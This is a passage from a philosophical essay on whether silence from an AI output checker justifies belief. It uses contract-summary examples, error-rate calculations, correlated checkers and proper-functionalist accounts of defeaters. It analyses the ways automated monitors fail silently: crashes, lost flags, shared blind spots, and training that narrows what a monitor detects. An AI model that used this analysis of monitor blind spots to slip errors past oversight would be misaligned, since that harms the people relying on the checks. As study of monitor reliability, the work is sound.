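Goldberg holds that the five conditions are together sufficient for the kind of reliability that turns a true belief into knowledge. His wording suits human sources, which investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup reword the conditions to also cover sources such as eyesight, which track whether something is so and make evidence about it available. We can therefore apply the reworded conditions to a program without treating it as a speaker.

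A monitor's silence is evidence only if the monitor has had time to detect a problem. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar had detected nothing, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that it would not have detected missiles in the first few minutes after a launch. The radar's silence was therefore no evidence that the alarm was false. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction because he doubted that a first strike would consist of only five missiles and he distrusted the system. Similarly, if a manager reads a summary while the checker is still working on it, the checker's silence is no evidence that the summary is accurate.

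### A checker that may not be running

Goldberg's conditions either hold or fail, but the manager may have only a rough idea of how likely each is to hold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the checker is not running, in which case it flags nothing. The chance of silence on a wrong summary is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent, and on a right one it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 91 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 3.25, and the chance that an unflagged summary is wrong rises from about 1.2 to 1.6 per cent.

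Improving the checker can only partly make up for this. Even if it caught every error while running, a 10 per cent chance that it was down would leave an unflagged summary with about a 0.6 per cent chance of error. Seeing no flag also raises the probability that the checker is down from 10 to 11.4 per cent, and a long run of silences would raise it further.

Flags can also get lost after the checker raises them. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's related requirement that evidence must spread beyond the source that first tracks it. News often passes from a reporter to a global agency and then to a national one, and can stop at any point. If 5 per cent of the checker's flags never reach the screen, and the manager overlooks 5 per cent of those that do, the chance that an unflagged summary is wrong rises again, to about 2.0 per cent.

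If she learns that the checker has crashed, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, so on Kotzen's definitions the news is an undercutting defeater for the support she got from silence. It would also be a rebutting defeater if the checker crashed because the contract file was badly garbled, since that probably confused the summariser too. Kotzen calls defeaters that both undercut and rebut "hybrid".

If nobody tells the manager that the checker has crashed, it is debatable whether she has lost any justification. Goldberg thinks that the reliability of a belief based on testimony depends partly on what happens in the speaker's mind. Gerken discusses an objection from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt, who imagines a doctor who seems to test a patient carefully for strep throat but is really guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient is just as justified in believing the diagnosis as if the test had been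 real. Gerken defends reliabilists who agree with Schmitt, on the grounds that hidden unreliability can deprive someone of knowledge without affecting her justification. By analogy, the manager could be justified, given what she knows, in treating an unflagged summary as 98.4 per cent likely to be right, even though the crashed checker's silence gives her no real protection.

### What makes coverage reliable?

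Pedersen and Kallestrup propose that the inference from silence works when, for a high proportion of claims p, a person who relies on a source has evidence that p if and only if p is true. If that person then lacks evidence good enough to justify believing p, the lack is itself evidence good enough to justify believing that p is false.

How we define a high proportion matters a great deal when faults are rare. Take the claims "summary 1 is wrong", "summary 2 is wrong" and so on, and count a flag on a summary as evidence for the claim that it is wrong. The flags match the errors in 895 of the lawyers' 1,000 cases, because the checker flags 40 wrong summaries and doesn't flag 855 right ones. But a checker that had crashed and never flagged anything would match in 950 cases, since 950 summaries are right. If a good match in actual cases were enough, the crashed checker would be the better source.

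Pedersen and Kallestrup leave room for a stricter reading, on which reliability also depends on what would have happened in similar possible situations. Even when the summary is right, the crashed checker fails this test, because it would also have been silent if the summary had been wrong. In *Knowing from not knowing*, Kallestrup (2016) similarly accepts reasoning from ignorance where a person would have known if things had been different. He thinks she can gain knowledge this way if she independently knows that she would have known. The manager meets this standard only if she has evidence about the checker besides its silence, such as the lawyers' tests.

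### Two silent checkers

A second silent checker lowers the risk by about the same factor as the first if the two checkers' errors are independent. Suppose the company adds such a checker, with the same rates as the first. It catches 8 of the 10 errors that the first checker missed and raises false alarms on a tenth of the 855 right summaries. That leaves 2 wrong summaries and about 770 right ones with no flag from either checker, so the chance of error in an unflagged summary is about 0.26 per cent. In terms of likelihood ratios, the manager multiplies the odds that a summary is right by 4.5 twice, once for each silent checker.

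If the second checker is a copy of the first, it misses the same ten errors, and the chance of error stays at 1.2 per cent however many copies are added. Suppose instead that the second checker misses five of those ten errors and its false alarms remain independent. The chance of error is then about 0.65 per cent, more than twice what the manager would calculate if she assumed independence.

The two checkers can miss the same errors even if the developers built them separately. A detection rate of 80 per cent may mean that a checker has an 80 per cent chance of catching each error. It may also mean that 40 of the 50 errors are easy enough for any decent checker to catch, while the other 10 depend on a cross-reference to another document that neither checker can open. In the second case, both checkers miss the same 10 errors. Only measurement can show how closely the errors of actual AI models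 coincide.

If the two checkers miss the same errors but raise false alarms independently, the second checker's silence can slightly increase the chance that a summary is wrong. On its own, that silence lowers the chance of error from 5 to 1.2 per cent, just as the first checker's does. But when the first checker has already been silent, the second flags some of the remaining correct summaries and none of the wrong ones, so the chance of error among the unflagged summaries rises from 1.16 to 1.28 per cent. This matches what Kotzen calls bidirectional defeat, in which information that supports a conclusion by itself becomes a defeater when there is other evidence for the same conclusion.

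The company would therefore do better to choose a second checker that fails on different summaries, even if it is less accurate overall. If the second checker caught only half of all errors, but that half included all ten that the first checker missed, the two together would flag every error in the lawyers' sample.

### When the rates do not fit the case

The 1.2 per cent covers only the faults that the lawyers counted. Suppose they counted only false statements, and another 30 of the 1,000 summaries state nothing false but leave out an important term. The checker tests only statements, so it flags these summaries no more often than the other accurate ones and is silent on 27 of them. Of the 865 unflagged summaries, 10 contain a false statement and 27 omit an important term, so more than 4 per cent are faulty. The checker's silence is no evidence that a summary is free of omissions, which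 affect 3 per cent of all summaries and 3.1 per cent of the unflagged ones.

An average may also hide large differences between kinds of contract. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contracts came from a supplier with an unusual layout, which confuses both programs:

| | This supplier | All other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Right and not flagged | 72 | 783 |
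| Chance that an unflagged summary is wrong | 10% | 0.25% |

The totals are unchanged, and 1.2 per cent is still the correct figure if the manager knows nothing else about a summary. But she usually knows the supplier. If the supplier is the one with the unusual layout, an unflagged summary is twice as likely to be wrong as an average unchecked summary. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make the related point that a sense of an automated system's overall reliability is little help in deciding whether it is right in a particular case.

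If she keeps dividing the contracts by length, language, date or author, she will eventually reach a group from which the lawyers read only two or three contracts, or none. There is no general rule for where to stop. A reasonable approach is to use the narrowest group that differs in a way likely to matter and still contains enough tested cases, and to treat the result as uncertain.

Rates also change over time. If the company starts buying from new suppliers and the summariser's error rate rises to 20 per cent, an unflagged summary will have a 5.3 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the checker's detection rate stays the same. That is slightly worse than what the manager used to get without a checker, and nothing on her screen will look different. The checker may well become less accurate on the new contracts too. When outputs have been selected for passing a check, the remaining errors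 tend to be ones the check cannot detect, so its earlier miss rate no longer applies.

### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo's standard for evidence requires the data to fit the hypothesis and the test to be severe. It does not use the probability that the hypothesis is true. For an unflagged summary, the test is severe if the checker would very probably have flagged the summary had it been wrong. That probability is 80 per cent for the original checker, 20 per cent for the checker that caught 10 errors in 50, and zero for a checker that has crashed.

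Both of Mayo's requirements are necessary. A program that flagged four out of five summaries at random would probably flag a wrong one, but its silence would fit a wrong summary as well as a right one.

Severity and probability can come apart because severity does not depend on how often the summariser is wrong. Compare three managers:

- One uses the original summariser and checker. Her unflagged summary has a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong and has passed a test that catches 80 per cent of errors.
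- Another uses a summariser that is wrong half the time, with the same checker. Her unflagged summary has passed an equally severe test but has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong.
- The last has no checker, but her summariser is so good that only 1.2 per cent of its summaries are wrong. Her summary is as likely to be right as the original manager's, and it has passed no test.

Someone deciding whether to act on a summary needs the probability that it is right, and the manager with the poor summariser would make a serious mistake if she considered only how good her checker is. Severity is a better measure of what the check has contributed. Using it also keeps a company from crediting its checker with the accuracy of its summariser, which is easy to do when almost every unflagged summary turns out to be right.

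### Is a low probability of error enough?

One simple view is that a belief is justified if it is probable enough. The single checker's silence raises the probability of the manager's belief from 95 to 98.8 per cent, so on this view it changes whether her belief is justified only if the threshold lies between those figures. If 95 per cent is enough, her belief was already justified without the checker, and if she needs 99 per cent, it still isn't justified.

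Any such threshold faces the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. If that is enough to justify believing of each ticket that it will lose, it seems to follow that one may believe that they will all lose, which is certainly false. Pollock's response was that the reasons defeat one another collectively. The reasons for thinking that all the other tickets will lose add up to a reason for thinking that this one will win, and since the same is true of every ticket, none of the beliefs is justified. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* shows how to treat Pollock's puzzles about collective defeat within standard probability theory, which Pollock had rejected as a measure of the strength of arguments.

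The lawyers' sample has the same structure. Each of the 865 unflagged summaries is very probably right, but ten of them are wrong, so nobody who knows the figures can believe all of them. A summary differs from a lottery ticket, though, because the checker's silence depends on the summary, whereas the odds against a ticket are the same whether or not it is the winner. If this summary had been wrong, the checker would probably have flagged it. Someone who thinks justification requires such a connection can accept the unflagged summary and still refuse to believe that a ticket will lose. On that view, the manager with the excellent summariser and no checker is closer to the ticket holder, unless the summariser's own reading of the contract provides the connection.

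The stakes may matter as well. Suppose reading clause 4 would take 20 euros' worth of the manager's time and would reveal any error. If she wrongly believes that cancellation is free, the company will have to pay a fee. On average, reading the clause is worthwhile if the fee multiplied by the chance of error is more than 20 euros. That means a fee above 400 euros with no checker, or above about 1,700 euros with a silent one. Silence should therefore change what she does only if the fee is between those amounts. If the fee is smaller, she need not read the clause either way, and if it is larger, she should read it even though the checker is silent.

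Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect only what the manager should do or also what she is justified in believing. On the first view, a manager facing a large fee may be justified in believing the summary but should still read clause 4, because checking takes little effort and a mistake would be expensive. In *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, Freedman (2015) argues that the best way to find the conditions for justified belief in testimony is to look at cases in which the belief matters to the person considering it. If the conditions found this way include how much the hearer could lose by being wrong, two managers could read the same unflagged summary with the same evidence, and only the one with little to lose would be justified in believing it.

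Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss a popular view that connects belief and action more directly. It holds that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. If the summary is one of the ten undetected errors, the manager violates this norm by relying on it, because she cannot know that cancellation is free when it isn't. She may be blameless, like someone who walks to the fridge for milk without knowing that a thief has taken it. But she cannot use the norm to decide whether to rely on the summary, because an undetected error looks the same to her as a correct summary. She has to go by the chance of error and the cost. If the fee is 200,000 euros, skipping the clause to save 20 euros makes sense only if the chance of error is below 0.01 per cent. Reaching that level would take five independent silent checkers, each as good as the original one.

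## What does silence justify if a monitor is judged by how it should work?

The calculations from the lawyers' sample need error rates, which most people who read an unflagged output don't have. But they often know what the monitor is for, and may have some idea whether it is working. According to a family of theories called proper functionalism, whether a belief is knowledge, or is justified, depends on whether the processes behind it work as they are supposed to.

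The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who uses "warrant" for whatever distinguishes knowledge from merely true belief. Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, argue for this version with an example that Roderick Chisholm attributed to Alexius Meinong. An ageing forest ranger believes that the wind is blowing whenever he hears the wind chimes outside his kitchen window. Without realising it, he has become too deaf to hear them, and he sometimes hallucinates the sound. One day he hallucinates it while the wind really is blowing. His belief is true, and nothing in his experience gives him a reason to doubt it, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing. Boyce and Plantinga attribute this to his malfunctioning hearing.

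The ranger's deafness matters just as much when he hears nothing. If he hears no chimes on a calm evening and concludes that there is no wind, he is right, but he would have heard nothing in a storm either.

### Plantinga's conditions and Bergmann's

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Plantinga holds, to a first approximation, that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions:

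1. The faculties that produce the belief are functioning properly.
2. Those faculties aim at true beliefs, and not at something else such as comfort or survival.
3. Their design plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way, in the right environment, are very likely to be true.
4. The believer is in the right environment, meaning the kind that the design plan is for.

A design plan specifies how a thing works when nothing is wrong with it. Plantinga models it as a set of triples, each with a circumstance, a response and a purpose. Both organisms and artefacts have design plans, and his lecture *Warrant* mentions computers among the artefacts. The contract checker's design plan would include a triple in which the summary contradicts the contract, the checker raises a flag, and the purpose is to alert the reader. In another, the summary agrees with the contract, the checker stays silent,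 and the purpose is to avoid interrupting her. Silence is therefore one of the checker's specified responses, and it can be correct or incorrect.

A checker can also miss an error without malfunctioning. One designed to catch 80 per cent of errors still meets its specification when it misses one in five.

Michael Bergmann adapted Plantinga's conditions into a theory of justification. He keeps the first three, drops the fourth, and adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (Graham 2023) describes a case of the kind that led him to drop the fourth. Aliens kidnap an ordinary person, put her in a vat, and feed her senses misleading signals from a computer. Most of her beliefs about her surroundings are false, but it seems wrong to call them unjustified, since she is responding to her experience just as she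 should. On Bergmann's theory, her beliefs are still justified because her faculties would be reliable in the environment they are meant for, but the beliefs lack warrant because she isn't in that environment.

A belief based on an unflagged summary can meet the third condition just because the summariser is accurate. To find out what the checker's silence adds, we have to apply the condition to the checker and ask whether its design makes it likely to flag a wrong summary.

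### How a design plan produces doubt

In *The Nature of Defeaters*, Plantinga defines a defeater by how a properly functioning person would respond to it. He imagines seeing what looks like a sheep in a field and believing that there is a sheep there. The owner then tells him that the field has no sheep, but that a dog that looks like one often goes there. If he is functioning properly, he gives up his belief. In general, D is a defeater for a person's belief B if any properly functioning person with the same other beliefs and experiences would drop B, or hold it less firmly, on coming to believe D and nothing else relevant.

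On this definition, the same information can be a defeater for one person but not another. Plantinga's example is a guidebook that wrongly dates the founding of the University of Aberdeen to 1595. A reader who believed the correct date, 1495, acquires a defeater for that belief unless she already knows about the misprint.

A defeater also need not be true, or even rationally formed. Plantinga describes a man whose paranoia makes it seem obvious that a friend is trying to ruin his reputation. The man then has a defeater for his earlier, rational belief that the friend likes him. By the same reasoning, if the manager has no reason to distrust a faulty checker, its false alarm defeats her belief in a correct summary and takes away that belief's warrant, even though the checker's silence cannot add any.

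Plantinga revises the definition to deal with parts of the mind that do not aim at truth. A seriously ill patient knows that the statistics make recovery unlikely but goes on believing that he will recover, because optimism improves his chances. If his mind is designed to work this way, proper function doesn't require him to give up the belief. Plantinga still calls the statistics a "purely epistemic defeater", meaning that they would lead the patient to give up the belief if only truth-aimed processes sustained it. A monitor's design can also include parts that do not aim at truth. If a company raises the threshold for warnings because its staff complain about interruptions, the checker will stay silent about some summaries that it rates as doubtful. The company intended that silence, but the part of the design that produces it aims at reducing interruptions rather than at truth.

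In *Some Remarks on BonJour on Warrant, Proper Function, and Defeasibility*, Ruloff (2000) gives the most detailed account of how defeat fits into Plantinga's first condition. The paper defends Plantinga against an example from Laurence BonJour, in which God has implanted in a man called Boris a faculty whose only task is to make him believe, truly and at the right moment, that the world is about to end. Boris seems to meet all four of Plantinga's conditions, yet he would be irrational to accept the belief. Ruloff replies that the first condition also covers the "defeater system", the part of the mind that revises beliefs in response to defeaters. Boris presumably thinks, as most people do, that beliefs which appear from nowhere are suspect, so he has a defeater, and a properly functioning defeater system would make him drop the belief. Ruloff concludes that a belief has warrant at a given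 time only if the believer has no defeater for it at that time.

If there is no defeater, the defeater system has nothing to do. Ruloff describes it as "idling", and the belief keeps its warrant. But a broken defeater system also does nothing, and the believer cannot feel the difference. The first condition therefore has to require a working system as well as an absence of defeaters. Having no doubts about a belief counts in its favour only if doubts would have arisen had there been grounds for them.

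Ruloff's own claim is narrower than this. He�says only that a working system will make the appropriate revisions once the person has acquired a defeater. This does not cover an earlier failure, where something in the person's experience should have given her a defeater and didn't.

### Johnson's objection

In 2011 the philosopher D. M. Johnson based an objection on that earlier step. The objection concerns experiences that should produce a defeating belief but don't because of a malfunction.

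For example, a man remembers parking his car in his drive last night and believes it is still there. In the morning he looks out of the window in good light and sees an empty drive. Normally this would make him believe the car has gone, but a small brain lesion prevents the sight from producing any belief, so he goes on thinking the car is in the drive.

It seems clear that his belief is no longer justified. Yet it appears to meet all of Bergmann's conditions. The belief came from his memory, which is reliable, aimed at truth and working properly. He doesn't take the belief to be defeated, because the thought that would have defeated it never occurred to him.

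Bergmann could reply that the man's sight is one of the faculties involved in his belief, so the belief fails the first condition after all. Johnson argues that this reply needs a deeply implausible view of our faculties. The man's belief came from memory, and its only connection with sight is that sight could have overturned it. But nearly any sense could produce evidence against nearly any belief. If that were enough, every faculty would be involved in every belief, and a man who had lost his sense of smell could no longer be justified in believing anything about his car.

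Bergmann could instead change the theory, for example by saying that the sight of an empty drive defeats the man's belief whatever it leads him to think. Johnson argues that the only plausible change would undercut the motivation for proper functionalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Bergmann's motivation to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's observation that the sensation of touching a hard surface has no logical connection with the belief that the surface is hard. Something else must therefore explain why the sensation supports the belief, and Bergmann thinks the design plan does. But if the sight of an empty drive counts against the man's belief independently of any design plan, then at least some evidence works without one, and it is less clear why other evidence should need one.

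### Malfunctions that matter and malfunctions that do not

For warrant, Plantinga can answer Johnson with his own statement that the first condition applies to the relevant portions of the defeater system, and the man's sight is surely relevant here. But this answer still needs an account of what makes a portion relevant.

Ghijsen (2016), in *A Higher-Order Rejoinder for Reliabilism*, proposes that whether a defeater system works properly matters to a belief's justification only if a working system would have prevented the belief. Ghijsen notes that this test avoids Johnson's counterexample. If the man's sight had been working, he would have stopped believing that his car was in the drive, so the belief is unjustified. A working sense of smell would have made no difference, so losing it does not affect the belief's justification. The test applies even if sight did not help produce the belief.

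Ghijsen developed the idea for another of BonJour's characters, Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of this power. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) attributes the problem with Norman's beliefs to monitoring mechanisms in his mind, which would have kept him from trusting such a strange source if they had functioned properly. His beliefs are therefore defeated by a doubt he should have had but didn't.

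Plantinga's distinction between internal and external rationality offers a further reply. People are internally rational if they form the right beliefs in response to their experience, and externally rational if the sources of that experience are working. The man with the empty drive is internally irrational because he doesn't respond to the experience he has. If the lesion had instead made him hallucinate a car in the drive, he would be internally rational, and the fault would lie in the source of his experience. Boyce and Plantinga take Bergmann's notion of justification to concern the processes that respond to experience. Bergmann could therefore require all of those processes to work, and use Ghijsen's test to exclude faults that make no difference.

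Some faults do make a difference and still seem harmless. Boyce and Moon, in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, describe four kinds of malfunction that are compatible with warrant:

- An external malfunction supplies the material for faculties that are working. A brain lesion causes a ringing sound, and the sufferer correctly believes that she seems to hear ringing.
- A redundant malfunction supports a belief that has good support already. Schizophrenia makes someone think that a man is a burglar, and later he sees the man burgling a house.
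- An inhibitor malfunction removes an obstacle. A drug stops a tired man's eyelids from closing, so he sees from the clock that it is midnight.
- A design-plan-engulfed malfunction is one that the rest of the system is designed to cope with, as when a brain adapts to damage and goes on producing accurate beliefs.

According to explanationist proper functionalism, a belief can have warrant even if some of the faculties behind it are faulty. The truth-aimed functioning of some of the faculties involved must explain why the belief is true, and must do so because their design is good. Unlike the harmless cases, Vivian's is one in which she hallucinates a pug in front of her while a real pug, which she has not seen, happens to be there. Her belief is true only by coincidence.

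Boyce and Moon's condition shows what a solution to Johnson's case has to explain, but it doesn't provide one. Suppose the man's car is in the drive after all, and a reflection in the window made the drive look empty. His memory explains why his belief is true, so the belief meets their condition. But the condition is only necessary, so the belief might still lack warrant for some other reason. His lesion also resembles the drug that kept the eyelids open, since in both cases a part that worked properly would have prevented a true belief.

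The resemblance is misleading because the two parts have different purposes. Eyelids close to let a person sleep, whatever the clock shows. Seeing an empty drive should remove the man's belief because it gives him a reason to think the belief is false. A proper functionalist can therefore restrict Ghijsen's test to parts whose purpose is to respond to reasons for doubt. The test then counts the lesion as harmful and the drug as harmless. That seems the best answer to Johnson, but it makes the verdict depend on each part's purpose, which is hard to establish for a trained monitor.

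### What is a trained monitor for?

Graham distinguishes between what an item's function is, whether the item is working normally, and whether it is fulfilling its function. A car on a mechanic's lift may be working normally, but it can't take anyone anywhere. Similarly, a checker with no access to the contract may be working normally but unable to detect any errors.

Graham describes two standard sources of functions, conscious design and selection. In conscious design, the designer assigns the item a purpose, and the structure she gives it sets the standard for normal working. On the selected-effects theory, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped to develop, an item's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why items of that type survived. The heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so only the pumping is its function. Millikan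 extends the theory to learned behaviour. Graham also discusses Justin Garson's broader version, in which items need not reproduce, provided that some in a population persist and others disappear because of their effects. The brain, for example, keeps some neurons and prunes others.

A designer can give a machine a function that no machine has ever fulfilled, but a function that comes from selection requires some past success. That success can be rare. Graham's example is that only about one sperm in a billion fertilises an egg, yet fertilising eggs is what sperm are for. So a monitor may not catch many errors even if selection has given it the function of catching them.

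Developers usually don't write a modern checker's rules by hand, but train it on summaries that people have labelled right or wrong until its flags mostly agree with the labels. If nearly all the wrong summaries in the training set contained a wrong date or sum of money, the checker might learn to compare figures and little else. Suppose the company later buys this checker and tells its managers that they can act on any summary it doesn't flag. If a summary then leaves out the word "not" and reports that the company may cancel freely, the checker would stay silent because all the figures are right.

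| Source of the function | What the checker is for | Its silence about the missing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's intention | Flagging any statement that contradicts the contract | It has failed to fulfil its function |
| Selection in training | Flagging figures that differ from the contract | It is working normally, and this error is outside its function |
| Present use | Telling managers which summaries they can act on | It has failed to fulfil its function |

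The developer's intention gives the checker a purpose but hardly any standard for how it should work inside, because nobody designed its internal structure. She can specify a detection rate, but if one error gets through, her intention doesn't determine whether the checker has malfunctioned. Selection is more informative here, because it defines normal working as whatever the checker was doing when the training procedure kept it.

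Training fits the selected-effects theory best when a developer trains twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on a test. Adjusting a single program step by step is more like learning by trial and error, which Graham also accepts as a source of functions. In either case, it may be unclear which effect the training selected. Comparing figures, detecting contradictions and agreeing with the people who labeled the examples would all have earned nearly the same score. If those people overlooked omissions, the training also rewarded the monitor for staying silent about them.

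Present use can mean either what a program is disposed to do or the purpose someone has assigned to it. Graham mentions a view on which a function is just a disposition that helps explain what a larger system does. A crashed checker has lost that disposition, so on this view it is hard to say it is failing at anything. But if a company assigns a purpose to a program it has bought, the program can fail at that purpose even after it crashes.

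The managers assume that silence covers the present use because the company has told them it does. Its actual coverage depends mostly on how the checker was trained. In the example, the assumed and actual coverage differ greatly, and nobody would discover the difference by confirming that the checker is working normally.

A thought experiment tests whether functions need a history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Ernest Sosa argued that this Swampman could have warranted beliefs, although neither a designer nor evolution has given his faculties a function. Proper functionalists could reply that functions need no history, but Boyce and Moon think this would leave little difference between proper functionalism and reliabilism. They deny that Swampman knows anything, and compare him with a girl called Gloria. Her sister spins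 the hands of Gloria's clock as a prank, and by luck they stop at the correct time. Three hours later the clock is still right, but Gloria doesn't know the time when she looks at it. In their earlier *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* (2016), Boyce and Moon used cognitive science to question the intuition behind the Swampman objection. They argued that an innate response may be a suitable way for one species to form a belief but not for another, so two creatures could form the same belief in the same way and only one of them have warrant for it.

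Graham thinks that Swampman can have warranted beliefs, and looks for functions that can arise without ancestors. Garson's version allows for such functions, since an item can acquire one just by persisting because of what it does. Suppose a disk error turned an abandoned program into an exact copy of a good checker. The copy would have no function at first, but it would acquire one if the company tested it against other programs and kept it because it caught more errors. This seems right for monitors, since the tests would also give the company its first reason to trust the program.

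### The reader's faculties and the monitor

The theory has so far dealt with the believer's own faculties, but a contract checker is not part of the manager's mind. Her relevant faculties include her eyesight, her understanding of the summary, and her habit of relaxing when she sees no warning. All of these keep working if the checker crashes.

We can treat the checker as part of the manager's surroundings, like a clock on the wall. Boyce and Plantinga discuss Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and so forms a true belief about the time. The viewer's faculties are in order, and she is on Earth, where they normally work well. The problem is in what they call the cognitive mini-environment, the immediate circumstances in which she forms this belief. They tentatively suggest that a mini-environment is favourable only if nothing in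 it conflicts with what a person takes for granted in using her faculties. The viewer takes it for granted that the clock is working, even if she never thinks about it. She is justified in her belief but lacks warrant for it. The manager would be in the same position if she relied on a crashed checker.

Alternatively, the checker could be part of a larger process that forms her belief, as Goldberg's view seems to allow. The first condition would then apply to the checker too, and if it crashed, she could lose justification as well as warrant.

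Graham's treatment of implanted devices favours the first approach. In an example from Keith Lehrer, Mr Truetemp has a device in his brain that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Graham holds that the device adds nothing to the warrant for those beliefs unless Truetemp acquired it in a way that gives it a function for him. Being designed to detect temperature isn't enough. If that is true of a device inside someone's head, it should also be true of a program that the company installed last week. A manager who has used the checker for years, and has learned from experience when unflagged summaries are right, may well have a habit of trusting silence that has a function for her. But the function belongs to her habit, and the checker is still something outside her that the habit responds to. Saying that her mind is faulty because the checker has crashed seems as odd as saying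 that someone's mind is faulty because their clock has stopped.

Even if the checker counts as part of the manager's surroundings, she may still need evidence that it works. In *Defeaters and Higher-Level Requirements*, Bergmann denies that a justified belief always needs a second belief about its credentials, but he adds that people often need one in practice to avoid having a defeater. The manager's belief can be justified even if she has never thought about the checker. But if she wonders whether it is running and realises she has no idea, that thought may defeat her belief, and she then needs evidence about the checker to be justified again.

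### Four test cases

In each of the following cases, the manager reads that cancellation is free, sees no warning, has no reason to suspect a fault, and believes the summary.

- **Dead monitor, false output.** The checker crashed overnight. The summary is wrong, and a working checker would have flagged it.
- **Dead monitor, true output.** The checker crashed overnight. The summary is right, and a working checker would have been silent.
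- **Undisplayed flag.** The checker finds a real error in the summary and raises a flag, but a fault in the display software keeps it off her screen.
- **Working monitor, unfamiliar inputs.** The developer built the checker for supply contracts in English, and the company uses it on leases translated from German. It runs exactly as specified and is silent, although it detects few errors in such leases. The summary happens to be right.

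| Case | Justified, if the monitor is part of her surroundings | Justified, if it is part of the process that forms her belief | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead monitor, false output | Yes | No | No |
| Dead monitor, true output | Yes | Yes, by Ghijsen's test | Only if her belief does not depend on the silence |
| Undisplayed flag | Yes | No | No |
| Working monitor, unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Depends on the source of the monitor's function | Only if her belief does not depend on the silence |

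If the monitor is not working and the output is false, she lacks knowledge because her belief is false. Whether the belief is justified depends on where her faculties end. If the monitor is part of her surroundings, she is responding properly to a screen without warnings, and her belief is justified. If the monitor is part of the process, it is a defeater system that would have prevented her belief if it had worked, so the belief is unjustified by Ghijsen's test. Theories that do not start from function may imply a different verdict.

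When the monitor has crashed but the output is true, a working monitor would not have changed her mind, so by Ghijsen's test the crash does not affect her justification. Without that test, Bergmann's first condition would make her unjustified on the process view, because part of the process is broken. Her warrant depends on what her belief is based on. If the summariser has a long record of accuracy and she would have believed the summary anyway, the crash resembles one of Boyce and Moon's redundant malfunctions, and she may know that cancellation is free. If a colleague has warned her that the summariser garbles cancellation clauses, and only the monitor's silence has reassured her, she is like the person who reads the correct time from Russell's stopped clock.

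The undisplayed flag is the closest of the four to Johnson's objection, because the checker has detected the error but the manager's belief does not change. The malfunction is in the warning system as a whole, whose purpose is to alert a reader. Still, the man in Johnson's kind of case sees the empty drive, whereas the manager never sees the flag. Her situation would match his only if the warning appeared in front of her and a fault in her own mind kept it from raising any doubt. She would then be unjustified wherever we draw the boundary of her faculties. Plantinga's account also covers an intermediate case, in which the warning reaches her as an error code in a list that she reads but doesn't connect with this summary. He would call that a potential defeater, which becomes an actual one when she sees the connection.

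When inputs are unfamiliar, the checker isn't broken. Graham distinguishes several grades of warrant. The lowest requires a process to work normally and to be reliable in normal conditions, and the next also requires the process to be in those conditions now. If we extend these grades to the checker, it meets the first but not the second, like the car on the lift. The manager therefore gets no warrant from the checker's silence, and has only the warrant that the summariser can provide by itself.

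On the process view, whether she is justified depends on what gives the checker its function, even when the program, the lease and the silence are the same. If the developer's intention gives it its function, the checker is for English supply contracts. Leases are then the wrong environment, but Bergmann's theory ignores the present environment, so she is justified. If present use gives it its function, leases are part of the environment the checker is for, because the company uses it to check them. Its design is bad for that environment, so the belief fails Bergmann's third condition and she is not justified.

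## What do other theories say about a warning that should have come and did not?

When a warning fails to appear, proper functionalists look for the part that broke. Other epistemologists start from the reader's evidence, from how reliably she forms beliefs, or from what she ought to have found out. Nearly all of them agree that a manager who reads the flag "clause 4 says the opposite" and ignores it is not justified in believing that cancellation is free. They disagree about whether a flag that never reached her can also undermine her justification. Those who think it can often call such a flag a normative defeater, but philosophers use that term in two different senses.

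### Two meanings of "normative defeater"

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey coined the term. As Graham and Lyons set out her definition, a proposition q is a normative defeater for a person's belief if three things are true:

1. She has evidence that justifies believing q.
2. If she believed q, that would count against her belief, because q indicates that the belief is false or unreliably formed.
3. She ought to believe q.

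In Lackey's example, a good optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice rejects the diagnosis for no good reason. As she leaves his office, she sees a car accident and believes that it happened. Her belief is true, but Lackey thinks it is unjustified, because Alice ought to believe that her eyesight is bad.

Other philosophers, including Goldberg, use the term for evidence that a person doesn't have but should. Graham and Lyons give the example of a letter hidden under a doormat where the person ought to have looked. On Lackey's definition, by contrast, the believer has the evidence but ignores it. Authors often treat the two definitions as one. Simion, for example, cites both Lackey and Goldberg in *Defeat* for defeaters that lie outside the believer's view.

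Either kind of defeater can arise with a monitor. Suppose the company emails its managers that the checker is down. A manager who reads the email but dismisses it has a normative defeater in Lackey's sense. If she should have read the email but didn't, she has one in Goldberg's sense.

### Graham and Lyons against Lackey

Graham and Lyons agree that ignored evidence can destroy justification, but they deny that it does so by creating a duty to believe something. In their view, the optometrist's report is evidence that Alice's eyes are unreliable, and together with what she saw, it doesn't support believing there was an accident. That is enough to explain why she isn't justified. They add that evidence usually permits a belief without requiring it, so defining defeaters by an obligation to believe would leave out many ordinary ones.

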